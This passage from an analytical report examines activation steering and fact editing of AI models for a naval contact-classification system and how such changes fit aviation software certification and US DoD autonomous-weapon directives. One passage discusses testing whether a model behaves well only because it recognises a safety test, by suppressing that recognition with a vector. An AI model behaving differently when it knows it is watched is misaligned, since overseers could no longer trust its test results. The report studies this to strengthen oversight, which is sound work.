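Ong and colleagues also cite several studies which found that steering towards harmless goals can weaken a model's safety training.

Fine-tuning a model beforehand may change what steering does to it. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* tests steering meant to reduce social stereotyping in models with and without fine-tuning. In the models without it, steering suppressed stereotyped answers. In the fine-tuned models, it mainly suppressed unrelated answers, but this was not visible in the overall scores. A navy would almost certainly use a fine-tuned model. Retraining the model instead of steering it can also have side effects. *SteeringSafety* (2025) cites evidence that training on human feedback can make a model more inclined to flatter its users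 and less truthful.

### Steering compared with prompting and retraining

If a sentence in the system prompt worked as well as a vector, the navy would have little reason to take on these risks. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared the options on two versions of Google's open model Gemma 2. They tried to make the models include each of 500 concepts in their answers to ordinary instructions. Another model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of these ratings, so a zero on any of them made it zero.

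Prompting averaged 0.89, and three forms of fine-tuning scored between 0.62 and 0.74. The best steering method, which learns its vector by training, reached 0.54, while the simple difference of averages scored 0.24 and sparse autoencoder features 0.17. But the difference of averages was among the best methods for detecting whether a text contained a concept, so a direction in the activations can detect a behaviour well and still be a poor way to control it.

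*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) later found that sparse autoencoders perform almost as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small adapter, if engineers select and label the features more carefully. LoRA trailed well behind prompting in *AxBench*, so this improvement does not put sparse autoencoders ahead of a good prompt.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) compared 23 methods on the same two models and measured side effects much more thoroughly. Some new steering methods produced a stronger intended effect than prompting. The leading one, A-PSR, uses trained vectors and adjusts their strength for each token. But every steering method that beat prompting in this way also caused more side effects overall. The overall figure gives equal weight to eleven measures. Some steering methods did better than prompting on individual measures, so a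 navy that cared most about one ability might rank the methods differently.

Yang and colleagues also built the interventions with English examples and then prompted the models in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table shows the results for the smaller model. Each cell gives the change in English followed by the average change in the other languages, on scales from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in the intended concept | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
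|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| A-PSR steering | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

The simple vector had the same intended effect in every language, but its side effects more than doubled outside English. Testers who checked only that the change still worked would have missed the increase. A similar shift might occur when the ship's model reads intercepted messages in a language the engineers did not use.

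In both comparisons, models had to insert a concept into a text, which is quite different from changing how readily a model reaches a judgement. Steering looks better in the corrigibility test, where the vector had a slightly stronger effect than a system prompt. Engineers can also adjust the strength of steering in small steps by changing α, while a prompt offers no simple way to ask for 10% more caution. Yang and colleagues found that, at low strengths, some vectors improved abilities they were not aimed at.

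Steering can also be better targeted than a prompt. A system prompt can affect every answer, whereas the defence against hidden instructions described above acts only on text from software tools. But this advantage depends on how the steering is designed. In preliminary tests, Anthropic found that ordinary feature steering was about as well targeted as prompting.

Steering's clearest advantage over retraining is its lower cost. Wu and colleagues used 144 examples for each concept and paid less than $0.00006 to generate each one, or under one cent per concept before the cost of running the model. Yang and colleagues found that the difference of averages keeps much of its effect with only a few examples, while the stronger learned methods need more. But these savings apply only to making the vector. Checking its side effects as Ong and colleagues did takes up to 1,920 answers, each rated on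 67 behaviours, and the navy would have to pay for tests on its own tasks whichever method it chose.

### Combining vectors

Suppose the engineers add a second vector to make the assessments shorter. If both vectors have length 1 and the engineers add them at the same layer and strength, the combined push along either vector is

1 + c

where c is the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 0 if the vectors are at right angles, positive if they point in similar directions and negative if they oppose each other. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between vectors for a concise tone and an expert tone, and 0.46 between vectors for a casual tone and an empathetic one. The formula gives 0.55 for the concise and expert pair, so each vector gets little more than half of its intended push. For the casual and empathetic pair it gives 1.46, which may be stronger than anyone has tested.

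Vectors at nearly right angles should interfere less. In *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) steered four models with 8 billion to 70 billion weights to answer briefly and in another language. Each vector worked alone if they chose its layer and strength well. The two also worked together when each acted at its own best layer, but less reliably at later layers, where they pointed in more similar directions. The standard of success was fairly lenient. One of the printed successes, a short German reply to a question about vaccination and herd immunity, is ungrammatical and never mentions herd immunity.

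Subbiah and colleagues had less success than Kang and colleagues, although both tested Llama 3.1 8B. When they combined two style vectors, the average expression of the styles fell by 16 to 40 points on a 100-point scale, depending on the model and the method. Putting the vectors at different layers, as Kang and colleagues did, often made the text incoherent. With four vectors, most methods no longer produced the desired styles. The choice of traits may explain the different results, since the language of an answer has little to do with its length, whereas several styles can conflict in the same sentence. Success with one pair of vectors is therefore weak evidence that another pair will work.

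### Errors after editing

Facts in a model depend on one another, and an edit can easily leave them inconsistent. Suppose engineers use ROME to correct the operator a model gives for a class of patrol boat. The model gives the new answer when an officer asks which navy operates the class. But if the officer asks for a list of the former operator's ships, the question has a different subject and therefore produces a different key, so the edit may have no effect. The model could then assign the same boats to two navies. Its other answers might also not reflect what follows from the correction, such as that boats of this class are now likely to be friendly.

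An edit can also change an unrelated fact whose key overlaps with that of the edited fact, as in the worked example of ROME above. Researchers usually check whether an edit succeeds, whether it carries over to rewordings of the question and whether unrelated facts stay the same. These checks can catch unwanted changes to unrelated facts, but they can miss related facts that should have changed and did not. Both kinds of error follow from how ROME works, and testers would have to measure how often they occur in the ship's own model.

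Damage can also build up over many edits. *HiEdit* (2026) notes that ROME and similar methods suit single edits but struggle with a long series. In its comparison, even some methods designed for repeated editing scored 0.0 after 8,000 edits. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) tracks five methods through 20,877 edits. With four of them, the model lost nearly all of its ability on general language tests within about 4,000 edits. With the fifth, which the paper introduces, the model kept its ability to the end, apart from a noticeable decline on one test.

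Several recent methods last as long or longer. *More Edits, More Stable* (2026) reports three that kept general ability largely stable through 30,000 edits to an 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) links the decline to growth in the edited weights, measured by the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared weights). Methods that take earlier edits into account slow this growth but can still fail after thousands of edits. Methods that give the same result as making all the edits at once did better.

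One ship is unlikely to need thousands of corrections, and for a handful of edits these results are fairly reassuring about the model's general ability. However, the tests use simple language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, and a model could pass them all and still misidentify which navy a patrol boat belongs to. The tests were also run after edits to facts, so they provide little evidence about edits to a tendency such as haste.

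### Steering as a test instrument

Developers also use steering to investigate models. Anthropic's researchers first turned features of Claude 3 Sonnet up and down to check that they had interpreted the features correctly. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a test for bias in which auditors add one vector for gender and one for race, at strengths from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, to measure how sensitive a model's decisions are to each.

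A laboratory could do something similar if its staff suspect that a model behaves well in a safety test only because it recognises that it is being tested. They could build a vector that suppresses this recognition, repeat the test and see whether the model behaves worse. If it does, they know that its weights can produce the bad behaviour, but not how often the unsteered model would behave that way, because steering may put the activations into a state that no ordinary input would cause. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility and calls such states "ungrammatical".

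*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a way to test whether a steered model reaches its answers as it would without steering. Researchers show a model ten English words with shuffled Spanish translations, so the examples no longer demonstrate the task. They then add a vector that can restore correct translation and compare the steered activations with those that correct examples produce. If the two differ, the model has reached the right answer by an unnatural route, and its behaviour under steering is a poorer guide to its behaviour without steering. A random vector of the same length is also a useful control. If it degrades the model's behaviour as much as the steering vector does, the cause is probably the disturbance itself and not the loss of any particular ability.

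### Image, sensor and military models

Nearly all of these experiments used language models, whereas much military AI interprets images, radar or sonar. The basic arithmetic carries over to images. *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* (2025) applies it to classifiers built on CLIP, a widely used image model. For each class of object, it calculates the difference between the average activations before and after fine-tuning. Engineers can use the resulting vector to steer the model or convert it into an edit.

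Image generators are harder to steer predictably because they build a picture over many steps. *Steering Fields* (2026) criticises using one fixed direction throughout, since the model's computation changes from step to step. The paper also notes that some methods accumulate errors when users change several aspects of an image.

There appear to be no published tests of steering or editing on radar, sonar or infrared models. The same kinds of failure could occur in these models, because the later layers of any deep network can transform an added vector in unexpected ways. The measured rates are unlikely to transfer, since a radar classifier has no equivalent of thoroughness or a formal tone. However, a radar classifier may be easier to check because it has a fixed list of labels. Testers can run recorded contacts through it with and without the vector and count every label that changes.

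Military tasks are almost as poorly covered. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) deals with a related problem in ready-made language models, but we found no steering study that used military tasks. The nearest experiment is EdgeRunner AI's weight edit, described above, which dealt with refusals. The navy would have to test for itself whether a vector can make a model slower to call fishing boats hostile without also making it slower to recognise an attack.

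## Which changes alter the certified baseline

Even if the vector tests well, the navy still has to decide whether the steered model counts as the one that officials approved. If it does, the crew can switch the vector on under the existing approvals. Otherwise, the model needs new approval.

A system's configuration is its parts and settings at a given moment. A baseline is a configuration that the responsible people have agreed and recorded so that later changes can be measured against it. Any departure from the baseline is a modification. Configuration control is the process an organisation uses to propose, assess, approve and record modifications.

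Civil aviation has some of the most detailed public rules on which changes alter a certified baseline. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) treats software as programs and, possibly, their accompanying data. Under its *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), the approved design of an aircraft's software includes at least the requirements, the design description, the source code, the executable program, an index identifying the configuration, and a summary of the work done to meet the standard. Before a certification flight test, FAA staff make sure that the correct version is on the aircraft and starts up properly.

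For a neural network, the baseline record has to include the weights as well as the code. The *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) notes that developers usually store the two separately, although the weights are "just as essential if not more essential" to the computation. By the same reasoning, the record has to include any steering vector, because nobody can reproduce the steered model's answers without it.

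A judgement about whether a change alters the baseline has to consider both the record and the test evidence, because a change can affect one without the other. Renaming a file makes the record wrong, but every test result still holds. If a technician instead loads a vector from a file that the index never listed, every listed item still matches its approved copy, but the running model is no longer the one that was tested.

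### Code, data or operator setting

Steering involves code, data and operator settings. The hook that adds the vector is code, and installing it changes the program that the testers examined, even if the strength is zero. The vector, the layer number and the threshold in conditional steering are data. The strength α is also data if engineers fix it, but it becomes an operator setting if an officer can adjust it at a console. With the vLLM plug-in described above, users can set almost everything except the hook.

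An approval that lists only the vector file would therefore leave out most of what determines the vector's effect. The classification also matters because aviation authorities have separate rules for programs, data that programs read, and settings that crews may change.

### Parameter data in DO-178C

DO-178C is the main international standard for aircraft software. RTCA, a US standards body, published it in December 2011, and its European counterpart EUROCAE publishes the same text as ED-12C. The standard deals directly with files that change what a program does, though it would not govern a model on a warship.

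The standard calls such a file a parameter data item. *PDI's*, by the training company AFuzion, defines the term as a data set that influences the software's behaviour without modifying the executable program, and that engineers manage as a separate item. Examples include calibration values, flight limits and tables that switch functions on or off. A steering vector fits the literal definition well.

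The main advantage of the category is that engineers can change a file without testing the whole program again. The FAA's *DO-178B/C Differences Tool* (2014) stresses that they may verify a file separately only if all of the standard's conditions are met. In paraphrase, there are four:

- Testing has shown that the program correctly handles every file that fits the defined structure and limits.
- The program copes safely with files that do not fit them.
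- Engineers can verify all of the program's behaviour that results from the file's contents.
- The project's records allow engineers to manage the file separately.

The file itself must also pass two checks, described in a short topic paper by the Forum for Aeronautical Software (2022), a joint RTCA and EUROCAE user group that does not make official policy. First, engineers must show that the file contains everything the requirements define and nothing more, and that each element has the correct value and is consistent with the others. Second, for all but the least critical software that the standard covers, they must show that their verification covered every element. The forum compares the second check to the coverage rules for code, which require developers to exercise every part of a program.

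In practice, this depends on when the file is filled in. The Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Parameter Data Items Clarifications* (2020) describes files that define the messages passed between components on a data bus. Developers normally complete these files before certification, and a later change needs impact analysis, re-verification and recertification.

Other files remain empty until after certification. The forum's example is an engine controller that uses a pressure sensor to calculate fuel flow. Sensors differ slightly, so the factory measures each one and loads a correction table made for it. Errors could make the engine flame out, and the software is at the most critical level. Nobody could produce the hundreds or thousands of possible tables in advance, so the authority certifies the program against a fixed table size and range of values, using one or more sample tables. The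 factory checks each real table in its acceptance test.

### Whether a steering vector qualifies

The engine table is the best argument for treating steering vectors as parameter data. By analogy, the navy would certify the model with a hook, a format and limits for the vector, and then accept new vectors as they arrived. The table below compares that proposal with the four conditions. The second column is an inference, since DO-178C does not mention steering.

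| Condition for separate verification | Does a steering vector meet it? |
|---|---|
| The program handles every valid file correctly | Only in the narrow sense that the hook adds the numbers properly |
| The program copes with invalid files | Yes, if the hook rejects vectors of the wrong length, size or origin |
| Engineers can verify all the resulting behaviour | No, for arbitrary vectors in a large model |
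| Engineers can manage the file separately | Yes, if it has its own version number and records |

*Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) considers whether a network's weights could count as parameter data and rejects the idea for large models because they fail the third condition. It argues that verifying all the behaviour that results from a file is practical for a small, simple set of parameters but impossible for a large model that people cannot understand.

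A vector is far smaller than a set of weights, but the number of possible vectors is still enormous. If a vector has 4,096 numbers, a common length in models with about 7 billion weights, and each number can take only two values, there are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible vectors, or about 10¹²³³. Limiting the vector's magnitude does little to restrict its effects, because vectors of the same small magnitude can affect refusals or tone, depending on their direction.

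The engine table also has many possible versions, but engineers know what each entry means. They can compare the corrected reading with a trustworthy pressure gauge, and nearby entries should give similar readings. They have no instrument for checking the 2,071st number in a steering vector. Comparing it with the laboratory's copy would show only that the file arrived intact.

The rule that tests must cover every element is also weak here. A hook adds all 4,096 numbers each time it runs, so a single test exercises the whole file. The navy could meet the wording of the rule by testing the system on one fishing skiff, but it would learn almost nothing from the result.

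Smaller networks may qualify more easily. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) describes software that treats a trained network's weights as parameter data. The low-level requirements specify every weight and a checksum, so the file can be checked exactly. A different set of weights would break those requirements, so the design does not permit loading new weights in service.

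A steered model could still be approved. The ordinary model fails the same condition, yet the 2022 paper concludes that a machine-learning component could meet the standard's objectives at its lowest level of criticality, Level D, by another route. If the navy accepted a sample of test cases as evidence for the original model, it could reasonably accept an equally good sample for the model with one particular vector. However, it can't use the shortcut and has to test the vector and the model together, as one item.

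The range is much easier to handle if the navy fixes the vector and lets only α vary. Even then, testing the two ends is not enough. In the worked example above, the skiff's hostility score was 1 − 3α, so it fell steadily as the strength rose. Suppose that a later layer responds once α passes 0.4 and adds 8 × (α − 0.4). At α = 0 the score is 1, and at α = 0.5 it is

1 − 3 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.1 = 0.3

The model labels the skiff hostile at both ends of the dial. But at α = 0.4 the score is −0.2, and the model does not apply the label at any strength between about 0.33 and 0.44. A tester who checked only the ends would conclude that the dial made no difference to this contact. A dial with five fixed positions avoids the problem, because testers can examine each position as a separate configuration. Two such dials have 25 combinations, which is still manageable.

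### Selectable options and user changes

DO-178C has two further categories that look useful for steering. One is option-selectable software, which contains several functions or versions and lets someone choose among those approved for the installation. The design must prevent anyone from accidentally selecting an unapproved combination. A steering dial with tested positions fits this category well.

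An operator such as an airline can change user-modifiable software without the certification authority reviewing each change, as long as the changes stay within constraints that the authority accepted at the start. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software, operators may treat parameter data as user-modifiable only if somebody has established that it has no adverse effect on safety, operational capabilities, the crew's workload, the fixed parts of the software or the mechanisms that protect them. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) adds that developers should build the modifiable part with at least the rigour required for its assigned level of criticality.

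The ship's vector would probably fail this test. It is meant to change when the model classifies a contact as hostile, which is an operational capability that affects safety. It could also add to the officers' workload by making the assessments longer. A vector that only changed the layout of a routine report would be more likely to pass, but the navy would have to show that it was harmless, given the side effects that Ong and colleagues measured.

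### Mission data files

Armed forces already change how weapons interpret sensor data without replacing the software. An aircraft's receiver can measure the frequency and pulse pattern of a radar signal, but it needs reference data, supplied in a mission data file, to identify which radar sent it. For the F-35 fighter, engineers combine several of these files into a mission data load, which controls what the sensors search for and how the aircraft identifies what they detect, including friendly radars. Different regions need different loads because their radars differ.

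A US laboratory at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida builds the loads from intelligence about foreign and friendly equipment. Its staff test them in the laboratory against simulated signals, and test crews then try them in flight. Ground crews can put the finished load on operational aircraft without installing a new version of the aircraft's software, but each load must be compatible with the version already installed.

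The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation has repeatedly criticised this process. In its annual report for fiscal 2018, the office found that the laboratory could create working loads but lacked the equipment to test and optimise them under conditions as demanding as combat with a near-peer enemy. Cumbersome software tools also slowed the work. In earlier reports, the office had warned that the laboratory had too few signal generators to imitate a crowded battlefield. A late load leaves pilots with outdated information about threats, and a poorly tested one may misidentify a radar when many are transmitting at once.

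The US military accepts changing mission data files alongside a fixed program, which is an encouraging precedent, but it does so with a dedicated laboratory, flight tests and separate loads under version control. A navy that wanted to send vectors to its ships regularly would need something similar, and experience with the F-35 suggests that the laboratory would soon become the bottleneck.

The comparison is weaker for individual entries. An analyst can trace a line in a mission data file to intelligence about one radar and correct it if the intelligence was wrong. The whole load still needs testing because entries can interact, as when two radars have similar signals. The components of a steering vector, however, work only in combination, so an analyst can't trace and correct them one by one. Mission data are therefore a better model for the facts an AI system consults than for its tendencies.

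### New standards for machine learning

The aviation industry is writing a machine learning standard, called ARP6983 by the US-based body SAE International and ED-324 by EUROCAE. A joint committee of industry, authorities and universities has worked on the subject since 2019. EUROCAE put a draft out for comment in August and September 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). In slides for an FAA meeting that August, the committee gave June 2026 as the target for publication (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). No announcement of the final standard's publication has been found.

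The first edition covers models that developers train before approval and then hold fixed. The working group's page at EUROCAE gives a target date of 30 June 2027 for both a supporting document for the standard and an analysis of the standard's gaps for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes a similar approach. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, published in March 2024, covers models that are frozen when the agency approves them and excludes those that keep learning in service. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more detailed guidance for trustworthy AI. EASA's rules do not normally apply to military aircraft, though military authorities may borrow from them.

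Neither body has published rules for steering, and the idea of a frozen model does not settle whether a steered model still counts as frozen. The better reading is that it does not, because freezing is meant to keep the behaviour in service the same as the behaviour tested, and a new steering vector changes it. This reading is inferred from the aim of the rule, and a supplier could still argue that the model is frozen because its weights have not changed. A regulator that wanted certainty would have to define a frozen model as one whose weights, activations and standing instructions nobody alters outside approved limits.

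US defence guidance on cybersecurity is more permissive about change. The US Department of Defense's guide to managing cybersecurity risk in AI systems (DoD, 2025) accepts that these systems may keep changing in operation, for example through new training data or additional models. It recommends that staff review a system's outputs at least at every re-authorisation, to see whether its security category should change. A vector installed soon after one re-authorisation might therefore escape this review until the next. The guide leaves performance expectations to other documents, so a valid security authorisation would not show that the steered model was still the one the testers had measured.

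### Six hard cases

No regulator has published a ruling on any of the following cases, so the verdicts are inferences from DO-178C, FAA guidance and how mission data is handled in practice. They cover only whether a change alters the certified baseline. Whether a modified weapon needs new senior review is a separate policy question.

A steering vector that officials approved along with the model does not alter the baseline. The record must identify the vector, its strength and layer, the hook that applies it and the exact model weights, and the testers must have run the model with all of them in place. Switching the vector off is then a modification. A crew that disabled it to restore the original model would be using a version that nobody had approved, unless the testers had also examined the model without the vector.

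An operator's dial with fixed stops is also within the baseline if testers have examined every position and the software refuses all other values. The case is weaker if the dial moves continuously between its stops, for the reason shown above. Testers could test closely spaced strengths and argue that nothing surprising happens between them, but they would need evidence for that, and fixed stops are simpler. The ship's log should record the dial's position for each assessment.

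A new vector from the supplier alters the baseline, even if the file is small and the supplier is trusted. Under the FAA's 2017 guidance, software loaded in the field should be protected against corruption and partial loading, and crews should be able to verify its part number. These precautions show that the ship received the right vector, but not whether it has the right effect.

The next step would be a change impact analysis, in which engineers work out what a change affects and what they must retest. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) includes configuration data in this analysis, especially data that switch functions on or off, and covers the parts that a change affects as well as those it modifies. For ordinary software, the analysis can let engineers skip most of the old tests. But a vector added at a middle layer passes through every later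 layer, so engineers cannot use the model's structure to justify leaving any task out of the retest. They can safely skip an old test only if they can show that the hook does not act on that test's inputs. Advance approval could shorten the process, but only for vectors within limits that have already been tested.

Editing a fact in theatre is the clearest modification of the six, because the weights no longer match the approved copy. Restoring the saved weights returns the model to its baseline. If ten ships each correct a few facts, the fleet may have ten different models with the same name. The National Academies committee foresaw this problem for models updated at forward locations and concluded that their updates would eventually have to go back to a central management system.

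For facts that change often, such as which navy operates a class of patrol boat, a separate reference file is usually better than editing the model. An analyst can read the file and correct one line, much as with mission data. Testers would still have to check that the model uses the file properly, including when an entry contradicts what the model learned in training. They would also have to check each new version of the file.

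Conditional steering is harder to classify if its trigger never fired in testing. An inspector would find no modification, because every file on the ship matches the approved copy. But the testers never saw the steered behaviour, which would first appear when a skiff set off the trigger in operation. DO-178C requires verification to cover every element of a parameter file, so the steering vector would count as unverified. The fault lies in the original approval, and the navy should treat the steered behaviour as not covered by the evidence until somebody tests it.

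A trigger that never fires in a long test may still fire fairly often in service. If it does not fire in 10,000 independent cases, the usual estimate is that its true rate is below about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. On a ship that assesses 2,000 contacts a day, it could then fire up to 0.6 times a day, or about every other day, and more often if the real contacts differ from the test set. Testers can avoid this by choosing contacts that should set off the trigger. They can also force it on and run the ordinary test set to see what would happen if it fired by mistake.

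If a system prompt was in place during testing, it belongs in the baseline, and changing it is a modification. Such a change can have a larger effect than a vector, as it did in the comparison by Wu and colleagues, even though it looks the least like a modification because it involves only a few sentences of plain language. A rule that controlled vectors but ignored system prompts would encourage engineers to make the same change through the prompt to avoid regulation.

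A system prompt needs approval because it affects every contact until somebody removes it. A question about one contact is an input, of the kind that testers sample. Officers type instructions to the model all day, and nobody could approve each sentence. An officer could still blur this distinction by pasting the same standing instruction into every question. The navy could reduce the temptation by testing several system prompts and letting officers choose among them, which would make the prompt a selectable option like the positions on the dial.

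## When a changed weapon needs new approval

A change can alter the certified baseline without voiding the most senior approvals. If the ship belonged to the US Navy, its engineers might have to record the new vector and retest the model with it, but the officials in Washington who had approved the weapon might never hear of the change. The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive sets a separate threshold for when a modification needs senior review.

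### The threshold for a new senior review

Paragraph 1.2.c(2) of the directive covers modified versions of autonomous weapons that have already passed senior review. A modified version needs a new review if its algorithms, intended missions, intended operating environments, intended targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those of the approved version. A difference in any one of these is enough if it also takes the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval. The weapon must then pass review again both before formal development and before fielding. The directive's glossary doesn't define "algorithm" or "substantially".

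The directive's two review stages suit a new missile better than a steering vector. Formal development usually begins after a preliminary design review, but engineers can compute a vector in an afternoon, so it may exist before officials could hold the first review. Officials would probably have to hold both reviews together, and the directive has no procedure for that.

The service that owns a weapon also submits it for review, so it makes the first judgement about whether a change is substantial. It can ask a working group of officials from the reviewing offices for advice, but it does not have to. The directive calls for a written record when a programme decides that a weapon is exempt from senior review, but not when it decides that a modification is too small to need review. A service could therefore decide, without telling the officials who gave the original approval, that a vector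 makes no substantial difference.

Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four kinds of weapon from senior review: semi-autonomous weapons, supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed ships, supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. Each exemption depends on how forces intend to use the weapon, so a modification can end it. If engineers changed a semi-autonomous missile so that it chose its own targets, it would need senior review, however small the change to its code.

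Paragraph 2.12.c makes combatant commanders responsible for enforcing this limit. These commanders, who direct US forces in a region or in a function such as special operations, must ensure that nobody modifies an exempt weapon to operate outside the exemptions without senior approval, but they can permit changes within the exemptions. Paragraph 2.12.a also requires them to use weapons consistently with their design, testing and certification. By inference, a crew would breach this rule if it switched on a vector that had not been tested on the weapon.

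### Testing after a change

Section 3 of the 2023 directive has a much lower threshold. It applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including those exempt from senior review. After a weapon's initial operational testing, "any further changes" must undergo appropriate testing to ensure they have not degraded critical safety features. The rule sets no minimum size for a change, although it leaves much of the detail to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation.

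The previous version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), was stricter. It required a regression test, which repeats earlier tests to see whether a change has broken anything. The 2023 text drops that term and requires the "best-available" means of testing. Both versions require the tests to identify any new operating states. Testers then had to examine every new or revised state under the 2012 text, but now do so as the director instructs. Under both versions, changes to the "state transition matrix" may require new operational testing of the whole weapon.

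For example, suppose an automatic gun that defends a ship against missiles has four operating states: safe, search, track and fire. Its state transition matrix marks each permitted move between states with a 1 and each forbidden move with a 0.

| From | To safe | To search | To track | To fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Search | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Track | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Fire | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

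If an update adds a "hold" state, in which the gun follows a target but cannot fire, testers have a new state to examine. An update that adds no state can still justify testing the whole weapon again. For example, if the entry for moving from search to fire changes from 0 to 1, the gun can now fire at something it has never tracked, even though the other 15 entries are unchanged.

Suppose an update lets the gun move from track to fire when it is 80% confident that the target is a missile, instead of 90%. The gun still has the same four states and its matrix has the same ones and zeros, but it might fire at twice as many objects. The matrix would show the change only if it held probabilities, such as 0.10 instead of 0.05 for the move from track to fire. The directive defines the matrix as one that "characterizes the ability of a system to transition" between states, which could describe a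 matrix of ones and zeros or one of probabilities. Steering usually resembles this change of threshold, so testers who used only ones and zeros would usually miss its effect.

A neural network has no short list of states. The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system", where "vector" means a list of values. A model's activations fit this definition, but they differ for every contact, so each fishing boat would put the ship's model into a new state and testing would never end. Testers could instead count only the weapon's modes, such as search and track. A vector used to change the model's judgements would then never create a new state, however large the change.

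A more workable reading, inferred rather than taken from official guidance, is that the state consists of the settings that persist from one contact to the next, including the vector in use, its layer, its strength and the system prompt. Raising the strength from 0 to 0.5 would create a new state, and testers would have to find out how the model behaves in it. The matrix would record who or what can move the model between settings. Only an officer can change an ordinary dial, but sensor data can also trigger conditional steering, so an enemy who alters a boat's appearance might be able to switch the steering on or off.

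Testers could also build a matrix of the model's labels, using recorded contacts. Suppose that, for boats that really were attacking, the original model drops the "hostile" label at 1% of sensor updates and the steered model at 5%. If the chance is the same at every update, the label lasts on average

1 / 0.01 = 100 updates without steering, and 1 / 0.05 = 20 updates with it.

At one update every two seconds, this is 200 seconds compared with 40. Both models might label every attacker hostile at some point, so counting correct labels would not show that the officers had lost most of their time to respond.

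### Whether a steering vector triggers senior review

The argument that a new vector requires a new senior review has four premises:

1. The weapon is an autonomous weapon that needed senior review in the first place.
2. The vector changes its algorithms.
3. The changed algorithms differ substantially from the approved ones.
4. The difference takes the weapon outside the scope of the approval.

Most of the systems that engineers might want to steer do not need senior review, because they are decision aids, semi-autonomous weapons or exempt defences. A human override does not by itself exempt a weapon, because the directive counts supervised weapons as autonomous. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes also needs review, even if the navy promises to use only the semi-autonomous mode.

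The second premise looks sound for any vector that affects which targets the weapon selects. A supplier might object that an algorithm is the procedure engineers have programmed, and that a vector is only data that the procedure reads, like an F-35's mission data. But a model's weights are also data that a program reads, so by this reasoning the supplier could replace the entire trained model and still claim to have the same algorithms. Steering also adds a step to the calculation. Engineers can often produce the same behaviour by editing the weights, so if the directive covered edits but not vectors, they could avoid review by using a vector.

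The argument would be harder to base on a change in the weapon's targets, because the directive refers to "intended target sets" and the navy never intended to attack fishing skiffs. A vector that prevents such attacks brings the weapon closer to what officials approved.

The hardest question is whether the difference is substantial, and the directive contains a good argument that a correction does not make a substantial difference. Before fielding, the senior officials must verify that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. That ability would be of little use if each correction had to wait for the same officials to meet again, so the original approval was evidently meant to cover some corrections.

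A change that engineers intend as a small correction can have large effects. Suppose testers run 1,000 recorded contacts through the weapon, of which 20 are real attackers. A steering vector removes the "hostile" label from 36 fishing boats, as intended, but also from 4 attackers. Only 4% of the labels have changed, but if the original model missed one attacker, the steered model misses five, which raises the miss rate from 5% to 25%. A service could call this change minor by citing the 4% and leaving out the missed attackers. The sensible measure is the change in errors that could kill people, because the size of the vector and the engineers' purpose are both poor guides.

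The navy needs test results to know whether the difference is substantial, but if it is, the officials should have approved the change before formal development began. Engineers would therefore have to build and test the vector in a laboratory first, and keep it off the ship until somebody had decided whether the difference was substantial.

The scope of the approval depends on what the reviewers wrote. If they approved a weapon with a named vector and a tested range of strengths, switching on that vector is covered. If they described only a mission and a type of target, the navy could argue that the approval covers any vector serving that mission. But the reviewers also had to verify test results for reliability and effectiveness, and those results came from the unsteered weapon. This objection is strong if the vector changes target selection but weak if it changes only the wording of a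 status message. Little information about senior review is public, so outsiders cannot check how broadly reviewers normally write approvals.

Together, the premises support a new review for a vector that noticeably changes an autonomous weapon's readiness to attack, unless the approval provided for it. They do not support a new review for every vector. A revised directive could remove much of the doubt by defining "system algorithms" to include anything that alters a model's calculations and by requiring a service to record why it considers a change insubstantial.

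### The ship's model under the directive

If the navy installs the model as decision support, paragraph 1.1.b(7) excludes it from the directive. The navy must then rely on its other rules for software and testing, even though the model's mistakes may be just as lethal. The CSIS proposals described above are meant to close this gap.

If the model is part of a semi-autonomous weapon, the weapon remains exempt from senior review because an operator still chooses every target. The vector counts as a change to the weapon, however, and needs testing. A vector that suppresses warnings could keep the operator from learning of an attacker until it was very close.

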